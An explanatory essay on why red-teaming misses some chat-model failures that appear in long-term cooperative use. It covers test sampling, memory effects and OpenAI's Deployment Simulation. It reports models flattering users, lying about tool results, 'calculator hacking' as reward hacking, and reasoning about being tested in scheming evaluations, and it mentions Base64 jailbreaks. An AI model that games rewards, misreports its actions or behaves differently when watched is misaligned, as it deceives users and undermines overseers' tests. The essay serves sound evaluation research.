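# What long-term cooperative use reveals about AI model failures that red-teaming misses

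## Two ways of finding out how an AI model fails

A chat model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to what a person types. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. Such models sometimes state falsehoods, help with things they should refuse, or flatter the user. Developers cannot find these failures by reading the program's code, so they have to run the model and examine its replies.

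One way to find out how an AI model fails is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, by hand or with automated attackers, usually before release. The other is to study cooperative use, in which people use the model in good faith for their own purposes. Failures in cooperative use can show up in the first reply or take days or weeks to appear.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red-teaming as a systematic search, by dedicated people, for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, which would include a tester who plays an ordinary customer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on what the practice covers or how to assess it. In practice, testers mostly take the role of an attacker. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025)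 reports that most safety evaluations score single replies to prompts that researchers wrote, and that longer tests often assume a malicious user. The paper separates such misuse from unintended harm, which happens in cooperative use, when someone uses a model for an ordinary purpose and hurts themselves or another person in the process.

### How developers test a model before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists one developer's version of the usual checks. The company published it after an update to its GPT-4o model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering. Other developers divide the work differently.

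The list starts with offline evaluations. The developer scores the new model's answers to stored sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. No user takes part, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Next, in-house experts who know the Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour, spend a good deal of time talking to the new model. OpenAI informally calls these spot checks "vibe checks". They are fairly close to ordinary use, except that the experts are at work and have no personal stake in the answers.

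Safety evaluations can stop a launch, and in May 2025 OpenAI described its own as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested how its models answered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It measured hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. In red-teaming, which was part of this safety testing, staff and outsiders attacked the most advanced models and any risky new product features. Separate tests checked whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

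The last stage was a small A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a few users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and usage patterns. This is the only stage on the list where people use the model for their own purposes, but a user who likes a bad answer counts in the new model's favour.

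Developers have changed their testing since then. OpenAI promised in the same account to let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes new rounds of automated red-teaming, repeat tests against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds, and tests on difficult requests taken from real users' conversations with released models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on single harmful requests and on conversations of several turns, and its standard set of evaluations also covers user wellbeing. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but in the longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor. Developers therefore test more than single replies, but none of the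 stages that the two companies describe here follows the same person for a month.

### Turns, sessions and memory

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A session is one uninterrupted conversation, as in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The distinction matters because a language model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) uses the term "stateless" for this. Any continuity a user notices comes from text that the surrounding software feeds back into the model.

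At every turn in a session, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of the next turn's input. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one. By the company's rule of thumb, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million is around 2,500. According to the same documentation, accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

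Reaching the context window limit usually no longer ends a conversation. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, on paid plans with a certain setting on, Claude summarises earlier messages when space runs short and then continues the chat. In the fourth week of a very long chat, the model may therefore be working partly from its own summary of the first week.

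Memory features do something similar across sessions. In April 2024, ChatGPT gained a list of saved notes, which it wrote mainly on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also picked out what seems useful from past chats without anyone asking, and a 2026 version updates what it has stored about the user as time passes. The result is a memory profile, a stored summary of facts about a user that the model receives in later sessions. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the material can also include files and connected email, depending on the plan and region. The sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

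Memory features are now common. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes memory as on by default for free and individual paid plans, though sensitive subjects such as health and religion are left out unless the user opts in. Claude's free users got memory in March 2026, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) noted that ChatGPT's free plan already had it.

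OpenAI illustrates the effect with a question about which flash equipment to buy for underwater photography. Without memory, the model produces a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it recommends a particular part based on the user's camera and housing, which is more useful. A tester who types the same question into a new account is therefore giving the model a different input than a long-standing user does.

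OpenAI describes its memory tests as checking whether the model carries facts forward, respects stated preferences and notices that time has passed. Whether stored facts tilt a reply towards what the user would like to hear is a separate question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) lists this among the forms of over-personalisation, the use of personal information where it is unnecessary, distracting, sycophantic or intrusive, and names two sets of tests that researchers have built to measure it.

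### What anyone can record after release

Once a model is public, its developer has deployment telemetry, the data that software records from real use, such as conversation logs, ratings, corrections and interruptions. There is far too much of it for people to read, so analysts often use an AI judge, a model that labels other models' conversations, for example as containing a failure or not. The labels are only as accurate as the judge, and a judge that is given one conversation at a time cannot detect changes between conversations.

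Researchers outside the companies mostly have to recruit participants. A longitudinal study measures the same people or conversations repeatedly over days, weeks or months, sometimes with random assignment to different versions of a model. In a diary study, participants record their experiences as they happen over a set period. Mitchell and colleagues count diary studies as field research because participants keep using the model as they normally would. A diary can include what happened after the user closed the chat, which logs don't contain.

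### Two meanings of "failure"

In the narrow sense, a model fails when its output is wrong or breaks the developer's rules. This is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a malfunction, where a system does not operate as its developer or user intended and produces incorrect or harmful outputs or causes a disruption. Someone who has the conversation, the facts and the developer's rules can usually tell whether the model failed. All the pre-release stages above mainly test for failures of this kind.

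In the broad sense, a failure is an effect on the user that builds up even though each reply looks acceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply passes a standard safety test, but over those months the student's decisions and emotional attachments shift in a worrying direction. Mitchell and colleagues describe a case where timing matters. A user who raises signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, while the same ten messages sent weekly suggest something more serious. A model that tracks the amount of text but not the time elapsed could treat the two users alike. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also attributes the emotional harms of sustained chatbot use to complex interactions between humans and machines.

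Sycophancy is a failure in both senses. OpenAI's written rules discourage it, so a grossly flattering reply is a failure in the narrow sense. Any reader might miss mild flattery in a single reply, but fifty such replies might still change how someone makes decisions.

Resistance to the broad meaning of "failure" comes partly from how harms are classified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts harms that arise because AI changes how people behave under a separate heading, "systemic risks". Under that scheme, relying too heavily on a chatbot is a side effect of the technology, and the model itself need not have malfunctioned. Mitchell and colleagues, who want developers to measure such effects, point out that satellite navigation can weaken people's spatial skills, but few people would call that a failure of the navigation system.

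The harder objection is about proof, and advocates of the broad meaning make most of the case for it themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that manipulative wording in a reply does not show that it influenced anybody; researchers have to show that it caused a measurable change in the person. Mitchell and colleagues add that outside events confound any study of natural use, and that people's goals change over months. Psychology questionnaires may not measure the right thing when researchers apply them to chatbots, and many have a Western bias. A user who never mentions a symptom may still have it. Tracking any of this also requires analysing months of private conversation, which users may not have knowingly agreed to.

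These seem good reasons not to call a particular case a failure until someone has compared the user with similar people who used a different model, or none. They are weaker reasons for dropping the broad meaning altogether. The narrow meaning also has a gap, because it depends on what the developer wrote down. If no rule mentions a gradual effect and the model said nothing false, then by definition the model has not failed, whatever happened to the student.

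### One question on day 1 and day 30

Marta, an invented user, works in an accounts office and would like to run a café. On day 1 she opens a new account with an AI assistant and asks whether it is realistic to quit in the spring and open the café. The reply contains the usual warnings, a question about how many months of rent her savings would cover, and a suggestion that she talk to someone in the trade. She rings her brother, who once ran a restaurant, and he is doubtful.

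Over the next four weeks the model helps her with a menu, a name and a letter to a landlord. Her memory profile now includes her plan to open a café in the spring and her liking for an encouraging tone. On day 30 she repeats her original question word for word. The reply calls the plan realistic and offers a week-by-week schedule, and nothing in it is false. This time she hands in her notice without ringing her brother.

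Whether the model failed depends on what happened between day 1 and day 30. If Marta supplied sound figures during the month, the warmer answer is right. If only the stored notes changed, this is an accumulated-context failure, which needs a long conversation or stored memory and is absent or rarer in a fresh session. Skipping the phone call would be a separate, user-change failure, which arises when using the model leads the user to trust it more or check it less. That could have happened even if the two replies had been identical.

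A red-teamer testing the model before release would probably never have asked Marta's question so plainly. Their notes would list prompts that push the model to endorse something reckless, such as putting a pension into a failing business, and record which ones worked and after how many turns. If they did try the plain question, they would ask it in a fresh session, and the model would pass.

A log analyst would have both of Marta's conversations among millions of others. An AI judge reading them one at a time would likely pass both, and a thumbs-up on day 30 would count as a success. An analyst who linked the sessions by account could compare the two replies and see the shift, if the logs also preserved the memory profile from each date. The logs would contain nothing about the brother unless Marta had mentioned him.

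Her diary would mention the brother. The entry for day 1 might read "useful, a bit discouraging, rang Tomas", and the one for day 30 "confirmed it, gave notice". She has no complaint to record. The diary also wouldn't explain why the answer changed, since she may not remember the first reply closely and can't see everything the model received about her.

Even with all of these records, comparing day 1 with day 30 doesn't reliably isolate memory's effect on the answer, because the model itself may have changed in the meantime. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A cleaner method is to ask the question on day 30 in both Marta's normal account and OpenAI's unpersonalised temporary chat, which uses no stored memories. Replies vary by chance, so the question needs to be asked several times in each. To learn whether Marta checks less than she used to, somebody has to ask her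 about it on both day 1 and day 30.

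## Why adversarial tests miss some failures: the theoretical case

Any test of a chat model is a sample, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible combinations of message, earlier conversation and stored memory. How much the test shows about ordinary use depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

The failure rate in use is an average over the mix of inputs that users send, P. Red-teamers measure an average over another mix, Q, which they choose so that the model will fail often. They usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a human or an AI judge scores as successful.

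Suppose a red team sends a model 900 hostile prompts and 100 ordinary ones. The model fails on 180 of the hostile prompts (20%) and one of the ordinary prompts (1%), for an overall failure rate of 18.1%. If one user message in 1,000 is hostile, the failure rate in use is 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 1%, or about 1.02%. A second model fails on 450 of the hostile prompts and none of the ordinary ones, so its overall failure rate in the test is much higher, at 45%. But if it really never fails on ordinary messages, its failure rate in use is 0.05%, about a twentieth of the first model's.

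Even two attack success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that what such a rate measures depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under. If one team counts the best of many attempts and another counts a single attempt, their rates measure different things. Inferring a failure rate in ordinary use from an attack success rate is harder still, since the attack tests don't include ordinary users.

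Software engineers had much the same argument decades ago. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares "debug testing", which looks for failures, with "operational testing", which samples expected use. In one invented example, a program has a common fault that spoils 1% of real inputs and five rare faults that spoil 0.1% each. Each tester runs six tests, and the developer repairs whatever faults they find. The operational tester has a 9% chance of finding any fault. A debug tester with good hunches has a 50% chance of catching each rare fault and a 97% chance of finding at least one. Yet the debug tester is slightly less likely to get the program's failure rate down to 1% (4.1% against 5.8%), because most of the faults found hardly matter in use. The example is contrived, but it shows that the method that finds more failures is not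 always the better one for making a program reliable.

### When reweighting can repair the sample

The 1.02% figure above came from correcting a skewed sample. The general method for this correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each test result by the ratio of its input's probability under P to its probability under Q. In the example, each hostile prompt's result is multiplied by 0.001/0.9, or about 0.001, and each ordinary prompt's by 0.999/0.1, or about 10.

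This works only if the tester knows both probabilities, or at least their ratio. Q must also give some chance to every input on which the model could fail in use, which statisticians call the support condition, because weighting can only rescale results that the tests produced. Even then, the corrected figure can still be unreliable. In the example, the single failure on an ordinary prompt accounts for 98% of the estimate, which would have been 0.02% if the model had passed that prompt.

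Some researchers have met these conditions by building the input mix themselves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, giving about 100,000 versions of each problem, all equally likely. Failures clustered heavily. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers sampled more often where failures clustered, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision.

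The same method works on replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its replies, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Such small probabilities are common. Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. However, harmless-looking rewordings of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one user's wording may be badly wrong for another's.

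Ordinary red-teaming doesn't meet the conditions. Nobody can state the probability that a particular tester would have written a particular prompt. Automated attackers keep moving towards whatever works, which "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). Their method starts from a fixed mix of machine-generated prompts and moves in steps towards worse outcomes, keeping track of the probability at each step. If each of four steps keeps the worst tenth, the last group has a probability of 1 in 10,000. That probability is valid for the machine-generated prompts, but the researchers warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the failure happens in deployment.

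A developer with conversation logs is better placed, because the logs are a sample from P. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) suggests oversampling the conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias. According to the paper, this would fail for risks that come from a model's new abilities if old conversations don't bring those abilities out, so the support condition still applies.

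### What a clean test can rule out

If a model fails with probability p on each independent turn, the chance that it passes all n turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in n independent turns therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule from medical statistics to safety tests. A model that gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57% on such prompts, or one in 174.

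Finding rare failures takes far more turns. A failure that occurs once per 100,000 turns has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in 10,000 representative test turns. For a 95% chance of seeing it, a tester needs about 300,000 turns. A service that handles a billion turns a day would produce the same failure about 10,000 times daily. This limit applies to representative tests as much as to adversarial ones.

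Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times more likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the harm rate is either 1 in 100,000 or half that, the same clean run is only 1.003 times more likely at the lower rate, which is practically no evidence.

These calculations assume independent trials. Test prompts often come in families written from one template, and a model that passes one prompt will probably pass the others in its family. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts count as about 2,900 independent ones. One person's turns over a month also form a family. At the same correlation, 100 turns from each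 of 100 users count as about 920 independent turns. Kaur counts an adaptive attack of a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, as a single trial.

Counting failures by prompt can also hide how often individual replies fail. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five replies to each prompt. Kaur points out that users receive replies, and readers cannot calculate the rate per reply from the published figure.

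The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs that the tester used. A model can pass the test however often it fails in use, if it fails only on inputs that users send constantly and the test almost never includes. A clean result therefore limits failures in use only if there is reason to think that the two mixes are alike and that the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make the second condition false. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test prompts may still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check that against.

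### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers still want to know about failures too rare to appear in their sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to much larger numbers of queries. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether one reply was harmful. A query that looks safe after one reply may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, so even a test with no harmful replies provides probabilities from which to extrapolate.

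The researchers then looked at the most dangerous queries. The worst query in 1,000 tends to be more dangerous than the worst in 100. When the probabilities are transformed into scores, the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to forecast the risk at larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst single query, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high.

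They also forecast the combined risk from many queries that are not alarming individually. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

The method is useful but limited in reach. The largest jump tested was a thousandfold, while widely used models receive billions of queries a day. A line through ten points also depends a good deal on which queries happened to be in the sample. The method further depends on test queries and later queries coming from the same mix. A test made of opening messages can support a forecast about many more opening messages, but not one about the thirtieth day of someone's use without a further assumption.

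Some failures cannot happen in a first session. If a model gives bad advice only because it misreads a stored note, the probability of that failure in a new account is zero, so the probability that n fresh sessions all pass is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1 for every n. Forecasting doesn't help either, because every elicitation probability is zero and there is no trend to extend. To find this failure, a tester has to supply the note.

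### What a failure needs in order to happen

It therefore helps to sort failures by what triggers them. Some occur only when the input is hostile. For example, a model might refuse a request for dangerous instructions but comply when an attacker rewrites the request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into seemingly random letters and digits. Red-teamers routinely try this, but people using a model in good faith have little reason to.

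Other failures need an input that is rare but ordinary. In one maths problem that Kim and colleagues used, a juggler has 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The small open model answered that 12 golf balls are blue, when the correct answer is 24. Any pupil might ask this question, but a red team looking for dangerous content has no reason to. A large enough sample of ordinary questions would eventually include something like it, though.

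An accumulated-context failure can appear only after a conversation has some history. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations for replies that broke a set of rules, such as those against flattery and claiming to have feelings. They found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply followed the rules and a later one did not. A test that scored only the first replies would have passed all 229. The researchers selected these conversations because they went wrong late, so the number doesn't measure how often this happens. The conversations were also very short compared with a month of use.

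A fourth kind of failure occurs only if the user changes. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone who relies too heavily on an empathetic model for mental health support and so delays getting professional help.

Finally, some failures appear only when a task is repeated across many sessions. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly asks a model to choose between a man and a woman who are equally good candidates, and it picks the man 52% of the time. Each choice looks reasonable on its own, but over 5,000 choices the model picks men about 200 more times than women, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. This can happen even if the recruiter's habits stay the same and the model has no memory of earlier sessions.

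This sorting is an aid to reading the evidence, and a real case can belong to more than one kind, as Marta's might.

### The argument from interaction harms

Ibrahim and colleagues are mainly concerned with changes in users, but their criticism of safety tests is also partly about sampling. They object that most tests score single replies and that longer ones assume a malicious user. Such tests leave out exchanges in which ordinary people and the model respond to each other. They also cite evidence that some behaviour starts late, with models sometimes expressing humanlike desires only after a few turns.

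They also object that standard test sets treat all users as the same. Researchers or paid online workers write the prompts, while real users differ in expertise, language and state of mind. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests according to who the user seemed to be, and responded with more toxicity to African American English than to Standard American English. A test set written by similar people in one variety of English therefore leaves out part of P.

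Their remaining objection applies even if the sample is fully representative. A test that records only the model's text can't measure what they call "interaction harms", the gradual effects of repeated use on a person. These effects are failures in the broad sense. For example, a million representative replies about quitting a job would not show whether the people who received them had stopped asking anyone else for advice.

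Ibrahim and colleagues want to track people's decisions, moods and dependence on the model, but they still see a use for single-reply tests. Once an experiment has shown that a certain kind of wording affects people, testing single replies for that wording becomes informative. They also accept simulated users, as long as someone checks the results against real people.

The paper's claim about what most tests do is based on reviews from 2023 and 2024, and developers now run more multi-turn tests. Its point about measurement holds up better, because a longer test conversation still doesn't show what happens to a person. But the paper argues for a kind of research and doesn't estimate how much harm current tests miss.

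### The case for red-teaming

Red-teaming finds catastrophic and deliberately caused failures that ordinary use almost never reveals, and it can find them before they hurt anyone. Its limits are therefore not a reason for developers to do less of it.

Representative samples are likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues, whose own method relies on real conversations, concede that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance is about 9.5%. They still consider stress tests necessary for such risks. How often a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in ordinary use is a poor measure of how much that failure matters. Frankl and colleagues judged a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, and they say they ignored the consequences. Their warning about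 wasting effort on rare faults therefore doesn't apply to faults that could kill people.

Attackers don't behave like a random sample of users either. A prompt that no ordinary user would write in a billion conversations becomes common once somebody discovers that it works and shares it. Attackers can also repeat a request thousands of times, which matters because many requests eventually drew a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B. For deliberate misuse, the relevant mix of inputs is the one attackers send, and a red team that searches as attackers do probably comes closer to it than a log of ordinary chats does.

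A single reproduced failure also proves that the model can fail in that way, which no number of clean runs could have settled, and gives the developer something to fix. Good hunches about where to look make adversarial testing more effective. In the invented program with six faults, a debug tester who is certain to catch all five rare ones reaches the reliability target every time.

A skilled attack can even make a clean result more informative. Kaur considers an attack campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, that failure is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response on a fixed test meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. If the campaign would also break 90% of safe models, its failure is no evidence of safety. To tell these cases apart, developers have to try the attack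 on a model with a known weakness and estimate how often it also breaks acceptable ones. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build models with known weaknesses but almost never publish how often the attack succeeds against them.

A failure found in real use has already reached a user. Researchers who study how users change find failures even later, because they have to wait for the change to happen.

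This is a strong case for red-teaming against hostile inputs, but a weaker one for other inputs. Jones and colleagues note that people searching for failures can find some that are too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Red teams could close some of this gap. They could load a month of Marta's notes into a session, ask her question, and catch a change in the reply, though they would still learn nothing about changes in Marta herself.

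## Adversarial prompts and real conversations compared directly

If the sampling argument is right, prompts that developers choose because they cause failures should be a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI has checked this on its own models using Deployment Simulation, a method it published in June 2026, in which an unreleased model continues conversations that real users had with an older model. OpenAI compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

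### How Deployment Simulation works

The method Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI starts with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with a released model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. If someone asked GPT-5.2 six questions about a tenancy agreement, for example, GPT-5.4 might receive the first five questions with GPT-5.2's answers, and then answer the sixth itself.

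In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. An AI judge then counts how often each listed behaviour occurs, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates, which makes a wrong forecast easy to detect.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which write out a chain of thought (reasoning in text) before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe a large part of ChatGPT use but not all of it.

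The comparison included 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, help with self-harm, or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, but they improved the simulation after the model's release and filed revised forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team first looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

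### Random messages against difficult ones

The rival forecast came from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real users' messages selected because earlier models had answered them badly. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant that error rates on a similar set "are not representative of average production traffic". Both samples in the comparison are therefore real users' messages, but one is random and the other was selected for failure. The comparison didn't include jailbreaks written by a red team or prompts from an automated attacker.

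Both methods covered nine categories of harmful content over three launches, which gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%), which is close to chance. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times.

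Failure rates on difficult prompts sometimes moved in the opposite direction from those in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such failures in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

The gap between 92% and 54% is less impressive than it looks, though, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the score was zero before and after every launch and could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. That still favours the simulation, but ten comparisons are too few to establish a difference of that size.

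The difficult prompts also don't give a rate directly, so the researchers estimated one by fitting a line to each category's earlier test scores and real rates, using three data points per category. The simulation does give a rate directly, and it is usually fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

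### The forecast that nothing would change

A much easier way to forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three (p = 0.66).

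The figures below, from Williams and colleagues, show some of the best and worst forecasts. All are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
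| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while a no-change forecast would have missed it completely. In the last three rows, the simulation predicted a rate below GPT-5.2's, but the true rate was above it. The scoring rule gives common behaviours more weight, so the miss on fabricated facts hurt the simulation's score especially badly. If the simulation had repeated the old rate in that one category, its average score would have been better than the no-change forecast's.

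The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. The researchers argue that the large changes matter most, which is reasonable because a developer most needs warning of a sudden rise. But a no-change forecast is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in categories that changed that much, so judging by those categories favours the simulation. A developer also can't identify them before release. When the simulation forecasts a jump, the developer has to decide whether to believe it, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation was not more reliable on average than expecting no jump.

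Two corrections weakened the results further. The team had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. Another error had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. With both fixed, the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts in estimating rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, up from 0.006). The researchers made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation. The comparison with the no-change forecast was not significant at any stage.

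### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator, then behaves as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The answer to the sum may well be right, so the user has little reason to complain.

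An ordinary question that involves some arithmetic is enough to trigger calculator hacking, so red-teamers are unlikely to look for it. GPT-5 did not do it, but its users had asked plenty of ordinary questions, and GPT-5.1 would do it when answering them in simulation. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of those simulated replies would have revealed the behavior before GPT-5.1 came out.

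The researchers ran that audit when they already knew about the problem, and they describe it as limited evidence. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was also more common than any other misaligned behaviour they measured, which made it easier to find. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. That result assumes the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, and a single past success is weak evidence for that assumption.

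The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the new replies and the originals must have come from the simulated surroundings. These surroundings caused most of the largest forecasting errors. Had they been perfectly realistic, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

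The team suspects the main cause was a difference in the software that ran the model, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, a second model simulated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a store of past tool responses, an AI judge could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones.

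### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking like real use, because they mostly are real use. Williams and colleagues collected conversations and test runs by GPT-5.2, then asked separate copies of the model whether each was a test. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

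A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone will check or score the model's behaviour. They found it in 62% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes) and 76% of runs on tests for reward hacking, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. On a mathematics competition, the detectors correctly identified nearly every run as a test, but metagaming appeared in only 1.5%.

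*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the outcomes of some tests of their behaviour. This awareness can also grow during training. In one long training run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of a model to 20.6% in a later one.

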